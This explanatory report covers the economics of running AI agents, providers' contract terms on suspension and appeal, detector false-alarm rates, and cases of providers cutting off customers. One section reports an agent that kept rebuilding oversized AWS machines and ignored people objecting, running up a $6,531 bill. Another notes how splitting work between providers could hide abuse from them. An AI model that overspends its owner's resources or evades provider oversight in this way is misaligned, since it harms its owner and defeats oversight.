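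In May Anthropic announced another change to its rules for outside tools. From 15 June, outside harnesses and its own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, would draw on a separate monthly credit. The credit would be worth $20 to $200 depending on the subscription, with usage charged at full API prices, and any unused part would expire each month, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI used the announcement to court Anthropic's heavy users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. Use of the SDK and third-party apps would still count against subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

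But in July the open-source harness Pi still warned users who logged in with a Claude subscription that they would pay per token, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic treated apps built with its toolkit differently from harnesses that connect in their own way. In October Anthropic gave subscribers to its larger plans API credits to spend through an API key, $100 a month on Max and $200 on Ultra.

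### What a busy agent costs

Take an agent that reads 20 million tokens and writes 1 million a day. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Without caching, the daily bill is

20 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $200

If each step adds the same amount of text to the resent conversation, the new text makes up 2/(n + 1) of everything the model reads over n steps. After 19 steps that is 10%, and the other 90% can come from the cache. Storing new text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or $10 per million tokens here, and reading it back costs $0.20. The bill then falls by about two thirds:

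2 × $10 + 18 × $0.20 + 1 × $40 = $63.60

The table applies the same calculation to other models, with prices from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | New input / cached input / output, per million | Per day, no caching | Per day, 90% cached | 30 days, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1 / $50 | $250.00 | $93.00 | $2,790 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $200.00 | $63.60 | $1,908 |
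| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $100.00 | $33.60 | $1,008 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $50.00 | $18.60 | $558 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.93 | $28 |

The OpenAI figures are for short prompts; the company charges twice as much for input when prompts are long. The cached columns apply to an agent that works without long pauses. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so an agent that wakes every half hour must either pay to store its conversation again each time or use a one-hour cache, which costs twice the normal input price to write.

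An Ultra subscription costs $200 a month, about a tenth of the metered price for the same work on Fable 5.2 with caching. It is hard to tell in advance whether the subscription would cover all of that work, because Anthropic states the plans' allowances as multiples of the Pro plan's, not in tokens, and Fable can use only half of the weekly allowance. An owner who runs out has to wait until the next week or pay API prices for the rest. If the owner uses an outside harness with an API key instead, Ultra's monthly credits cover about three days of this agent's work.

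An agent on metered billing pays for itself if it earns more than it spends on tokens and a computer. A small rented server adds about 30 cents a day to the cost of tokens, so the agent on Fable 5.2 has to earn about $64 a day with caching, or $2.66 an hour around the clock. Without caching, it has to earn about $200 a day, or $8.35 an hour.

Failed jobs raise the bar. If a client pays P for each job that succeeds, and a share q of the agent's n attempts succeed, the agent needs

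n × q × P > C

where C is its daily cost. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. If the agent had the same success rate on jobs that pay $20, it would need to fit eight attempts into its daily tokens to break even.

Small price changes can decide whether such an agent survives. Imagine one that earns $70 a day. At the prices of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, its tokens would have cost $93 a day. In September Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), which would have brought the bill down to $79.50. The lower prices of Fable 5.2 would make the agent profitable, by about $6 a day. A 10% price rise would put it back at a loss, even if Anthropic did not know the agent existed.

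Buying a model through a cloud provider may not be cheaper. Anthropic charges the same token prices on the platform it runs through AWS's marketplace as it does when selling directly, although AWS and Google set their own prices for the services they operate themselves.

### The $6,500 bill

Limits can protect an agent's owner as well as the provider. In May 2026 an agent on AWS tried to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running their own miniature internet. Lan Tian, a member of the network, titled a first-hand account of the episode *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

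*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent rented five machines, each with 48 processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Whenever the set-up failed, the agent ran the same template again, creating more machines and load balancers without removing the old ones. Most of the cost came from these repeats. Members of the network noticed the agent, argued with it and fed it nonsense to exhaust its memory, but it carried on. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours and owed $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so what the operator knew and intended is less certain than the sums.

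A machine quota could have prevented most of this. Any limit below 48 processors would have blocked even the first machine, and the operator would have had to ask AWS for a higher limit. A billing alert would have been less useful, because cloud billing runs about a day behind an agent's spending, according to Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Wiggers describes a second case in which thieves used a small agency's stolen AWS keys to run Claude through Bedrock, at a cost of $14,000 in a day.

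A rate limit puts a ceiling on such losses, even when nobody is watching. If an account can send at most 100,000 new input tokens a minute to Fable 5.2, its input can cost no more than

0.1 × $8 × 1,440 minutes = $1,152 a day

A flat subscription gives stronger protection against unexpected bills, because an agent stuck in a loop stops once it has used up the week's allowance, unless the owner has agreed to pay for extra usage. The people who lost flat pricing for OpenClaw therefore lost this protection as well as a discount.

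### Price changes at other companies

Several companies that sell coding agents had already moved away from flat prices in 2025. In June, GitHub began enforcing monthly limits on requests to the stronger models in its Copilot assistant and charging four cents for each request beyond them. The same month, the code editor Cursor replaced a fixed number of requests with a dollar allowance, then apologised and gave refunds after customers received unexpected bills. Anthropic added its weekly limits in August and estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Google suspended some subscribers who connected third-party harnesses.

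These changes have generally tightened allowances rather than raised prices per token. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, costs $4 and $20. Competition seems to hold prices down at the top of the range too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at the same basic price as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Forkast reported, and Anthropic's next model was 20% cheaper. Comparing basic prices can still mislead an agent's owner. With 90% of its input cached, the example agent would have cost $93 a day on Astra and $79.50 on Fable 5.1.

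AWS cut the price of renting some Nvidia machines by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving blocks of them by about 15% in January 2026.

In May 2026 Axios suggested that flat-rate AI subscriptions might not survive as agents became common. They have survived so far, with larger allowances for customers who pay more, and supporting outside harnesses has become a way for providers to win customers. OpenAI continued to support OpenClaw after Anthropic stopped covering it. When The Decoder questioned whether OpenAI could keep its prices if it faced the same surge in demand, Steinberger replied, "We're working on it."

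## What do providers' contracts allow, and how are hosted agents reviewed?

The contracts that let providers change prices and limits also let them suspend or close an account. Large customers can sometimes negotiate their own terms, but most people accept the standard ones by clicking a button.

The table compares the standard terms of the three hyperscalers with those of two model providers. AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement in June. Microsoft's subscription agreement dates from March 2019, but the company changed the product terms attached to it every month this spring, according to SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy. Google Cloud revised its terms five times between February and September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies. The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 version of its services agreement. A later summary, ConductAtlas'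 *OpenAI Business Terms*, lists much the same grounds for suspension and the same kind of liability cap. The Anthropic column follows clauses that ConductAtlas quotes or summarises.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, unpaid bills, serious breach | Risk to customer data, unanswered infringement claim, unpaid bills, breach | Policy violation, security risk, legal duty, late payment or risk of it | Legal duty, breach, security emergency | Breach, legal duty, higher costs, cut-off by a supplier |
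| Notice of suspension | At the moment of suspension | In advance unless urgent; 30 days for unpaid bills | 24 hours to fix a policy violation, with wide exceptions | Reasonable efforts to warn | None in several cases |
| Closing an account without a breach | 30 days' notice | Trial and free accounts, at any time | 30 days' notice | Can decline to renew, with 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | None in the suspension clause | Through the online console | Through a web page | None in the usage policy |
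| Customer's data | 30 days to retrieve it, with exceptions | Microsoft may delete it 60 days after an unresolved suspension | Access normally ends with the contract | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days of termination | No liability for data lost through a suspension |
| Liability cap | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | No liability for suspensions |
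| Changes | New terms apply on posting; 12 months' notice before dropping a major function | Pay-as-you-go prices can change on notice | Material changes apply 30 days after posting | New prices apply after 14 days; notice if an update removes functions | Emails customers when terms change |

If a customer breaks Google Cloud's acceptable use policy, Google asks for a correction and waits 24 hours before suspending anything. But another clause in the contract lets Google skip the wait. It allows immediate suspension for breaching the contract's restrictions, which include a ban on using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy.

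Similarly, AWS's promise of 30 days to retrieve data does not apply when AWS terminates "for cause". The contract's definition of cause includes some cases where the customer may have done nothing wrong, such as a government request or the end of AWS's relationship with a company whose technology it uses. An owner who keeps the only copy of an agent's memory on AWS could lose it in such a case. The contract makes customers responsible for their own backups.

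Anthropic can suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, according to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes. An agent could therefore stop running because of a dispute between Anthropic and a cloud provider that the agent's owner has no contract with. Anthropic can also suspend a customer if serving that customer would materially raise its costs.

The liability caps mean customers bear most of the loss from a mistaken suspension. Suppose a firm has paid AWS $3,000 over the past year and loses $100,000 in business while its agents are down. It could recover $3,000 at most, and probably less, because the contract also rules out claims for lost profits and for the unavailability of the service. OpenAI's agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but a customer would find either hard to prove if an automated detector had made an ordinary error.

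Customers have some protection against changes to the service. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it drops a "material functionality" of a service, although the clause doesn't specify whether a single model sold through Bedrock counts as one. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which requires 30 days' notice. These terms are little help to an owner whose agent breaks because a newer and better model behaves differently, since the service has not lost any functions.

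### Clauses that bear on agents

AWS's contract requires the customer to be someone who can lawfully enter into contracts. An AI agent cannot legally do so, so a person or an organisation has to hold the account, even though Garman told Furrier, "We think about agents as the customers." A self-sovereign agent of the kind that Qu and colleagues describe would need a human or a company to sign for it, or would break this term by opening an account.

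Under the agreement, AWS customers are also responsible for all activity in their accounts, including anything an agent does, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the contract. The operator of the agent that scanned DN42 would therefore have had little ground for refusing to pay, and AWS's reduction of the bill looks like a concession.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make users responsible for the actions their agents take and the content they share. Users must give clear instructions, set limits and provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences." If an agent makes a wrong purchase, the user has to take it up with the bank or payment company.

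That wording does not require a human to approve every risky action. Microsoft's *Transparency note* for its agent service comes closer to identifying where approval matters. It urges caution where actions are irreversible or highly consequential, and gives finance, healthcare, legal work and housing as examples. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* requires technical and operational safeguards in all applications built on its AI services, including those that act autonomously.

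Microsoft's *For Online Services* requires customers to design their systems so that an interruption does not make people, property or the environment unreasonably unsafe. A hospital that uses an agent to watch for dangerous drug combinations would therefore need another way to catch them while the agent is suspended. Google Cloud forbids what it calls high-risk activities altogether.

A provider's rules on automated access can apply beyond its own cloud. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy explicitly covers AI agents, and it bans using the cloud to access other Google products in ways that break those products' terms. If an agent on a rented Google machine collects YouTube videos against YouTube's rules, its owner could lose the machine. In June 2026 Microsoft extended its scraping ban, which had covered only its generative AI services, to all its online services. According to SAMexpert,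 the new wording is broad enough to raise doubts about automated extraction in general, and it makes no exception for customers who extract their own data.

A provider may allow an outside harness to log in one way but not another. Anthropic has one set of terms for individual subscriptions, including Claude Code used through a subscription, and another for commercial customers. OpenClaw, for example, lost access through subscriptions but kept it through API keys. Google has also rewritten the terms of Antigravity, its coding tool, to address outside harnesses.

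Providers' contracts forbid an owner to get around usage limits by spreading one agent over several accounts. Google Cloud forbids customers to avoid fees or quotas by creating multiple accounts that act as one, and OpenAI forbids setting up its services to avoid usage limits. Microsoft's software licensing rules similarly require a company that pools many people's access through one piece of software to have a licence for each person, and Microsoft extended this rule to AI agents in May 2026, SAMexpert reported.

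All three hyperscalers and OpenAI restrict resale. OpenAI lets customers build its models into their applications and offer those to the public, but they may not lease out an account or sell API keys. A business can therefore sell the work its agent does, but the agent may not sell spare access to another agent.

Customers who serve the public must also enforce the rules on their own users. AWS requires them to suspend a user as soon as they know the user has caused a breach. OpenAI first asks the customer to act against the user and steps in if the customer is slow.

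### Controls on hosted agent platforms

Providers sell tools that help customers control their agents. Permissions, usually set by the customer, determine which data and services an agent can use, and logs record what it did. In ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, an organisation's administrators can suspend a user's access, read and remove content, and consult logs. But OpenAI can itself remove a customised version of ChatGPT, or an agent that a business has built for ChatGPT, at any time and without notice.

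AWS introduced a stricter kind of control in December 2026. Furrier reported that its Greenlight service uses automated reasoning to verify specific rules for agents. Automated reasoning tries to prove mathematically that a rule holds in every possible case, while ordinary testing checks only the cases someone thought to try.

Suppose a shop's agent must never pay a refund of more than $500 without a manager's approval. A thousand test refunds might all pass, yet miss an odd combination of discounts and currencies that lets the agent pay $600 without approval. A proof would rule out every such combination covered by the mathematical description of the system. It would not stop the agent from splitting a $900 refund into two payments of $450, which the rule as written allows.

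Furrier presents Greenlight as a way for organisations to let agents act independently while still controlling what they may do. This suggests that the customer decides which rules to check. AWS's acceptable use policy also applies, so an agent that provably follows its owner's rules can still lose its account.

Microsoft's AI code of conduct now applies to every model that customers deploy on Foundry, its agent platform, including other companies' models, according to SAMexpert. Customers would have to leave Foundry to avoid the code. Microsoft also monitors how customers use its AI services with automated classifiers, which flag likely violations, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms May 2026* (2026).

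### What providers can see

Without looking inside a rented machine, a cloud provider can tell who pays for it, how many machines the account runs, how busy they are and which internet addresses they contact. If the agent uses a model run by another company, the provider can also see the machine contacting that company every few seconds, but encryption hides what the agent sends.

The cloud provider could also inspect a hosted agent by reading unprotected disks or memory, but contracts limit this. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide or maintain its services or to comply with the law. Google Cloud reserves a broader right to review customers' applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable use policy.

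A model provider has a much better view of what the agent is trying to do, because it receives the whole conversation, including the results of tool calls. But it sees only text, so if an agent's instructions describe a computer as the user's own, it can't easily check whether that is true. It also doesn't see any steps that the harness sends to a different model.

This division of knowledge can help someone hide abuse. For example, an agent might draft fraudulent emails with a hosted model and send them from a rented server. The model provider would see the drafts, which may look like ordinary marketing, and the cloud provider would see a burst of outgoing mail. Either might miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone who saw both. If the agent ran an open-weight model on the rented server instead, normally only its owner would see the drafts.

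When a cloud provider resells a model, both the provider and the model's developer may have rules for the same agent. Anthropic (2024) required customers who used Claude through Google's cloud to also accept a contract with Anthropic.

### From a flag to an appeal

Google Cloud documents its review process in more detail than the other providers' contracts do. A case involving its generative AI services can go through these steps:

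1. Automated safety tools detect possible abuse and flag the account.
2. Google may then log the customer's prompts, but only to review them and decide whether a violation has occurred. The contract leaves open whether a person or another program does the reviewing.
3. Google emails the project's owner and asks for a correction, normally within 24 hours.
4. If the owner does not fix the problem, Google may suspend the project. This shuts down its workloads and locks users out.
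5. The owner can appeal through the online console by explaining what the project is for and what they have done to fix the problem. In most cases Google aims to reply within two business days.
6. Google restores the project or leaves it suspended. After nine months it marks a suspended project for deletion, and it deletes everything about 30 days later, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Some stored files go much sooner.

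A late payment, a copyright complaint or signs of a stolen password can also lead to suspension, even if no one has looked at the customer's prompts. In September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google also gave itself the right to suspend customers who use slow payment methods, such as bank transfers, if it reasonably judges that they might not pay.

These deadlines suit a business with staff on call better than an agent that runs unattended. If Google sends a warning on Friday night, the owner has until Saturday night to respond. An owner who appeals over the weekend may wait until Tuesday for an answer. After a suspension for unpaid bills, the owner may have to restart some services by hand.

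An agent on Google Cloud can also be affected by its owner's use of other Google services. If Google disables the owner's whole Google account, for instance over something in Google Photos, the owner also loses access to Google Cloud. Google Cloud recommends giving every project a second owner, because one active owner is enough to keep it running.

The two model providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish less about their procedures. OpenAI commits to working with customers to restore access promptly once they have fixed the problem, and its usage policies point to an appeals page, according to ConductAtlas. A customer who disputes OpenAI's decision must try to settle informally for up to 60 days before arbitration, which is too slow to save a job in progress. Anthropic's usage policy lets it throttle, suspend or terminate accounts but doesn't specify a notice period or an appeal process, according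 to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination for Policy Violations*. Anthropic does accept appeals through an online form.

### How often a flag is wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 950 abusers, misses 50, and flags 999 of the 999,000 innocent customers. The chance that a flagged account is abusive is then

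950 / (950 + 999) ≈ 49%

These figures are invented, but the result depends heavily on how common abuse is. The same detector does much better or worse if that changes:

| Abusive accounts | Abusers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

Human review can remove most of the errors. If reviewers clear 90% of the innocent customers and confirm 95% of the abusers, about 100 innocent customers and 900 abusers remain, so nine out of ten restrictions are correct. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 1,949 flags would take about 325 hours. A large provider could afford to do this once, but it would be expensive if the detector runs every day.

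Agents may trigger more false alarms than people because they send more requests. If a detector wrongly flags one request in a million, an innocent person who sends 50 requests a day has about a 0.15% chance of a false alarm in a month, compared with 26% for an innocent agent that sends 10,000 a day. These figures assume that errors are random, but errors are more likely to cluster on certain kinds of work. An agent that tests its owner's network for security holes might set off the detector repeatedly, while a bookkeeping agent never does.

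The provider also has to decide whether to suspend flagged accounts before reviewing them. In the example with 0.1% abuse, doing so stops 950 abusers and interrupts 999 innocent customers. This does more good than harm only if the average abuser would cause at least 1.05 times as much damage before the review as a suspension causes the average innocent customer. A fraud ring might easily cause that much damage, but a customer who breaks a rule on scraping might not.

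The provider has reason to suspend sooner than this comparison suggests, because under its contract innocent customers bear most of the harm a suspension does to them. Fear of losing business gives it a reason to wait, but mainly with large accounts. A narrower restriction, such as blocking outgoing email while a reviewer looks at the case, would do less damage if the flag is wrong. Microsoft commits to suspending only the "minimum necessary part" of its services for paying customers, and OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep restrictions narrow in a security emergency.

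## What has happened when providers cut off agents and their builders?

Providers have sometimes cut off far more of an account than the part that caused the trouble. The best-documented cases involve both cloud and model providers, with customers ranging from one developer to a hosting company with millions of users. No government is known to have ordered any of these cut-offs.

### Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025

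Windsurf, a coding tool with a built-in agent, bought access to Claude from Anthropic and included it in its own plans. News had leaked that OpenAI intended to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In June 2025 Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

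Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships", as The American Bazaar (2025) reported. Two days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access was its reported purchase by OpenAI, and added, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

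*AI Neutrality* (2026), a legal paper, points to Anthropic's competing coding agent, Claude Code, as another incentive. But Cursor and GitHub Copilot also compete with Claude Code, and both seem to have had direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day, when Windsurf did not. That fits Kaplan's explanation better than a general wish to hold back rival coding tools.

Windsurf stayed online because Anthropic supplied only some of the models it offered. Free and trial users lost direct access to the Claude 3 models and had to supply their own Anthropic API key to keep using them. Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other companies that hosted the models, but not enough for all its users. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Windsurf had nothing to appeal, because Anthropic had decided to sell it less.

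Direct access returned for paying users on 16 July, about six weeks later, with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. By then OpenAI's purchase had fallen through. Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed to buy the company.

### Google and OpenClaw users, early 2026

At Google, Mohan went on to lead Antigravity, a coding agent, and in February 2026 he had to defend Google's suspension of some Antigravity subscribers. They had connected OpenClaw to their accounts, and it sent its requests with the login token that Google issues for Antigravity, so it could use the models at the subscription price. Two months later, Anthropic dealt with similar use by charging separately for it.

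According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Mohan wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers and that Google had to shut off access quickly. "Malicious" was a strong word for paying customers who had connected a popular tool, and Mohan acknowledged that some of them had not known about the rule. Google offered those users a way to regain access.

Google and its users disagreed about how much access Google had cut off. Mohan said that people had lost only Antigravity and could still use Gmail, YouTube and Photos. Some users replied that they had also lost Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and one posted an email from Google saying it had disabled their entire account. The email cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw (PiunikaWeb, 2026), so it is unclear whether OpenClaw was the cause.

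After complaints, Google announced an automated reversal for everyone it had banned for using outside tools. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, several people confirmed that they had their access back. But the reversal may not have reached everyone. In *Google AI Pro subscriber*, another thread on the forum, a paying customer described an appeal that Google had not answered. Google's subscription support staff told the customer that they did not support Gemini CLI and referred the customer to GitHub, which is a different company.

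A worse case followed on Google Cloud on 31 March. An employee of a small organisation installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to Google's Gemini models through the organisation's cloud account. The test lasted about two hours. Within 12 hours Google froze the whole account, including unrelated databases and a marketing dashboard, according to the employee's post, *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026). The employee admitted breaking the terms but objected that Google had not warned them, slowed the agent or blocked only the project that contained it.

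The freeze also locked the organisation's backups, which it had made with Google's own tools. The organisation paid for support, but the support staff could only tell it to wait for the appeal. Six days later the account was still frozen. These details come from one customer, without a reply from Google, but every step is possible under Google's published contract terms and review process.

### Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026

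Railway sells hosting to developers who do not want to manage their own machines. More than three million people use it. It owns some machines and rents more from AWS and Google Cloud, where it spends about $2 million a month, according to The Stack (2026). On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account.

Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's account of that night:

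| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google lifts the suspension, but the machines stay off and the disks stay out of reach |
| 22:35 | Software on AWS and on Railway's own machines starts to become unreachable |
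| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Machines at Google begin to recover |
| 02:47 | GitHub limits Railway's requests, which blocks some logins and new builds |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and login work again |
| 06:14 | Railway finishes the main recovery and watches for further faults |

Khanduri and De Arkland say the suspension began at 22:20, which cannot be right if staff found it at 22:19. It probably began at about 22:10. If so, the suspension lasted about 19 minutes and the outage about eight hours, which is nearly all the downtime that a service with 99.9% availability has in a year.

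Lifting a suspension does not immediately restore a customer's services. After its provider lifted a mistaken suspension, Railway had to wait for disks, machines and network connections to recover separately, then bring its own services back in stages so that a backlog of jobs did not overwhelm them. Its systems also retried so many failed requests to GitHub that GitHub rate-limited them.

The damage spread beyond Google because Railway's edge proxies, the machines that receive incoming traffic, relied on a system on Google Cloud for a list of where each customer's software was running. The proxies kept temporary copies of this list. When the copies expired, the proxies could no longer find software on AWS or on Railway's own machines, although that software was still running. An agent in this position might have kept sending requests and spending money while its owner had no way to reach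 it.

Railway's customers had no contract with Google and no account there whose suspension they could appeal. They also could not retrieve their database backups, because the dashboard and the API were both down. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

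Google published no explanation at the time. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google suspended the account "incorrectly", in an automated action that affected many accounts, and did not contact individual customers first. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that Google had seen a surge in abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Both versions could be true if Google warned the accounts where it had found mining and then suspended a wider group. Railway runs its customers' programs under its own name, so a customer mining cryptocurrency could have made Railway appear responsible. Neither company has confirmed this.

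TechRadar reports that Railway complained Google took nearly an hour to engage, but according to Railway's own timeline, Google lifted the suspension seven minutes after Railway filed its ticket.

Railway took responsibility for the design that let the failure spread. It had moved most of its customers to its own machines in 2025 but left its API and main database at Google because it considered the risk acceptable. It now plans to run the database across AWS and its own machines and to use Google Cloud only as a backup. These changes would protect Railway if any one cloud provider suspended it, whereas running in several of Google's data centres would not.

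### A locked Google account, November 2026

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. Noah works at Railway, according to *虚偽説明？またGeminiでGoogleアカBAN報告、「想定外」として調査へ* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. Antigravity had required an identity check before Noah could use its models, and Google disabled the account during the check. Millions of people saw the post. In *A Google account ban just went viral*, Sharma (2026) says it alarmed other developers, many of whom concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using an AI coding tool.

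Google gave a different reason in its on-screen notice. It wrote that the account appeared to be one of several that someone, or possibly a bot, had used to break its policies, and that the account would not be deleted before October 2027. Google restored the account within a day and said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended it by mistake. According to *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026), Noah had activated a free trial on the account after leaving it unused for a long time, and this combination had looked like fraud. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly confirmed that Antigravity use was not the cause.

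The incident was therefore not a punishment for running an agent. It still mattered to people who run agents, because an attempt to start using one had helped trigger a false alarm, and the penalty covered every Google service on the account. Developers pointed out that they would lose a coding tool if Anthropic or OpenAI banned them, but a Google ban could also take away the email address they needed to reset their other passwords.

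Another complaint that weekend showed how one restriction can lead to others within the same company. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze Andersen's payments account over an attempt to buy fried chicken with an Android phone. The freeze stopped Andersen's advertising income, which caused the developer's YouTube channel to be removed from the programme that pays video makers.

Google rewrote Antigravity's terms on 1 December, three days after Noah's post. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the two versions. The old terms let Google suspend a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new terms, users who commit a violation can lose only their Antigravity access, and they can appeal to get it back. The violation "will have no impact on your broader Google account."

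The new terms also settle part of the dispute over outside harnesses. Another harness may now start Antigravity and give it a task, as long as it runs Google's software unmodified. It still may not take Antigravity's login token and call the model directly, which OpenClaw did in February. Users also may not share or pool accounts. Developers can therefore build tools around Antigravity, while Google keeps control of how Antigravity sends requests, including how often it can reuse cached text.

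These terms would not have helped Noah, whose account Google locked for suspected hijacking, not for breaking Antigravity's rules. Google's wider use of text-message verification addresses such cases and should let more people unlock an account in seconds without waiting for an appeal.

### Two cases outside AI agents

Amazon's removal of Parler in January 2021 is the best-known example of a cloud provider choosing to cut off a customer. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, AWS told Parler that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that it did not believe Parler could moderate such material. AWS gave Parler a little over a day's warning and suspended its account late on 10 January.

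Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also let AWS suspend or terminate immediately if a customer was in breach. AWS kept Parler's data available so that Parler could move it, but Parler took about five weeks to return with another host. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores within days of AWS cutting it off.

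Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in 2025. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said it did so because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not read the unit's files. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

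By then, according to the Guardian, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere, within days of the first article. A long review makes a provider less likely to punish a customer wrongly, but it also gives a customer that did break the rules time to leave.

### Warning, damage and publicity

| Case | Who acted | Warning | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Cloud provider | A little over a day | About five weeks, with another host |
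| Windsurf, 2025 | Model provider | Less than a week | About six weeks, for paying users |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Cloud provider | Seven weeks after the first press report | No return reported |
| OpenClaw users on Antigravity, 2026 | Model provider | None reported | Varied, with at least one appeal unanswered |
| Small organisation testing OpenClaw, 2026 | Google, as both kinds of provider | None | More than six days |
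| Railway, 2026 | Cloud provider | None, according to Railway | 19 minutes for the account, eight hours for services |
| Noah's Google account, 2026 | Google's account security systems | None reported | Within a day |

Customers got some warning when executives decided to cut them off, but apparently none when Google acted against suspected abuse. Windsurf had a few days to find other suppliers, while Railway learned of its suspension when its own systems began failing. Google has a reason not to give notice, since a thief could use the time to steal more. But this makes it harder for an agent's owner to prepare for a mistaken suspension than for a commercial dispute.

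The damage depended more on how much the customer kept under one account than on what the customer had done. One organisation's databases stopped after a two-hour test of OpenClaw, whereas Windsurf kept working after losing several of its most popular models. An owner could limit this risk by giving an experimental agent its own account, with separate payment details and a backup kept elsewhere. That would not help if the provider linked the two accounts and suspended both, and Google's notice to Noah cited links with other accounts.

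Publicity seems to have helped some customers. Millions of people had seen Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to fix the problem, while the subscriber whose appeal went unanswered had only a forum thread. But Google lifted Railway's suspension within minutes, before most of the public complaints, so a large customer with its own account manager may not need publicity. In the Israeli case, press coverage led Microsoft to cut a customer off.

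Public pressure also led Google to limit its penalties for all Antigravity users, including those who had not complained, even though the case that prompted the outcry turned out to have a different cause.

### The cases nobody reports

These cases cannot show how often providers make mistakes. Journalists hear about suspensions that affect well-known companies or get wide attention online, and the obscure customers described here are known only because they posted on a public forum. There is no public record of customers who lost an account and quietly opened another elsewhere, or of abusers whom providers correctly stopped.

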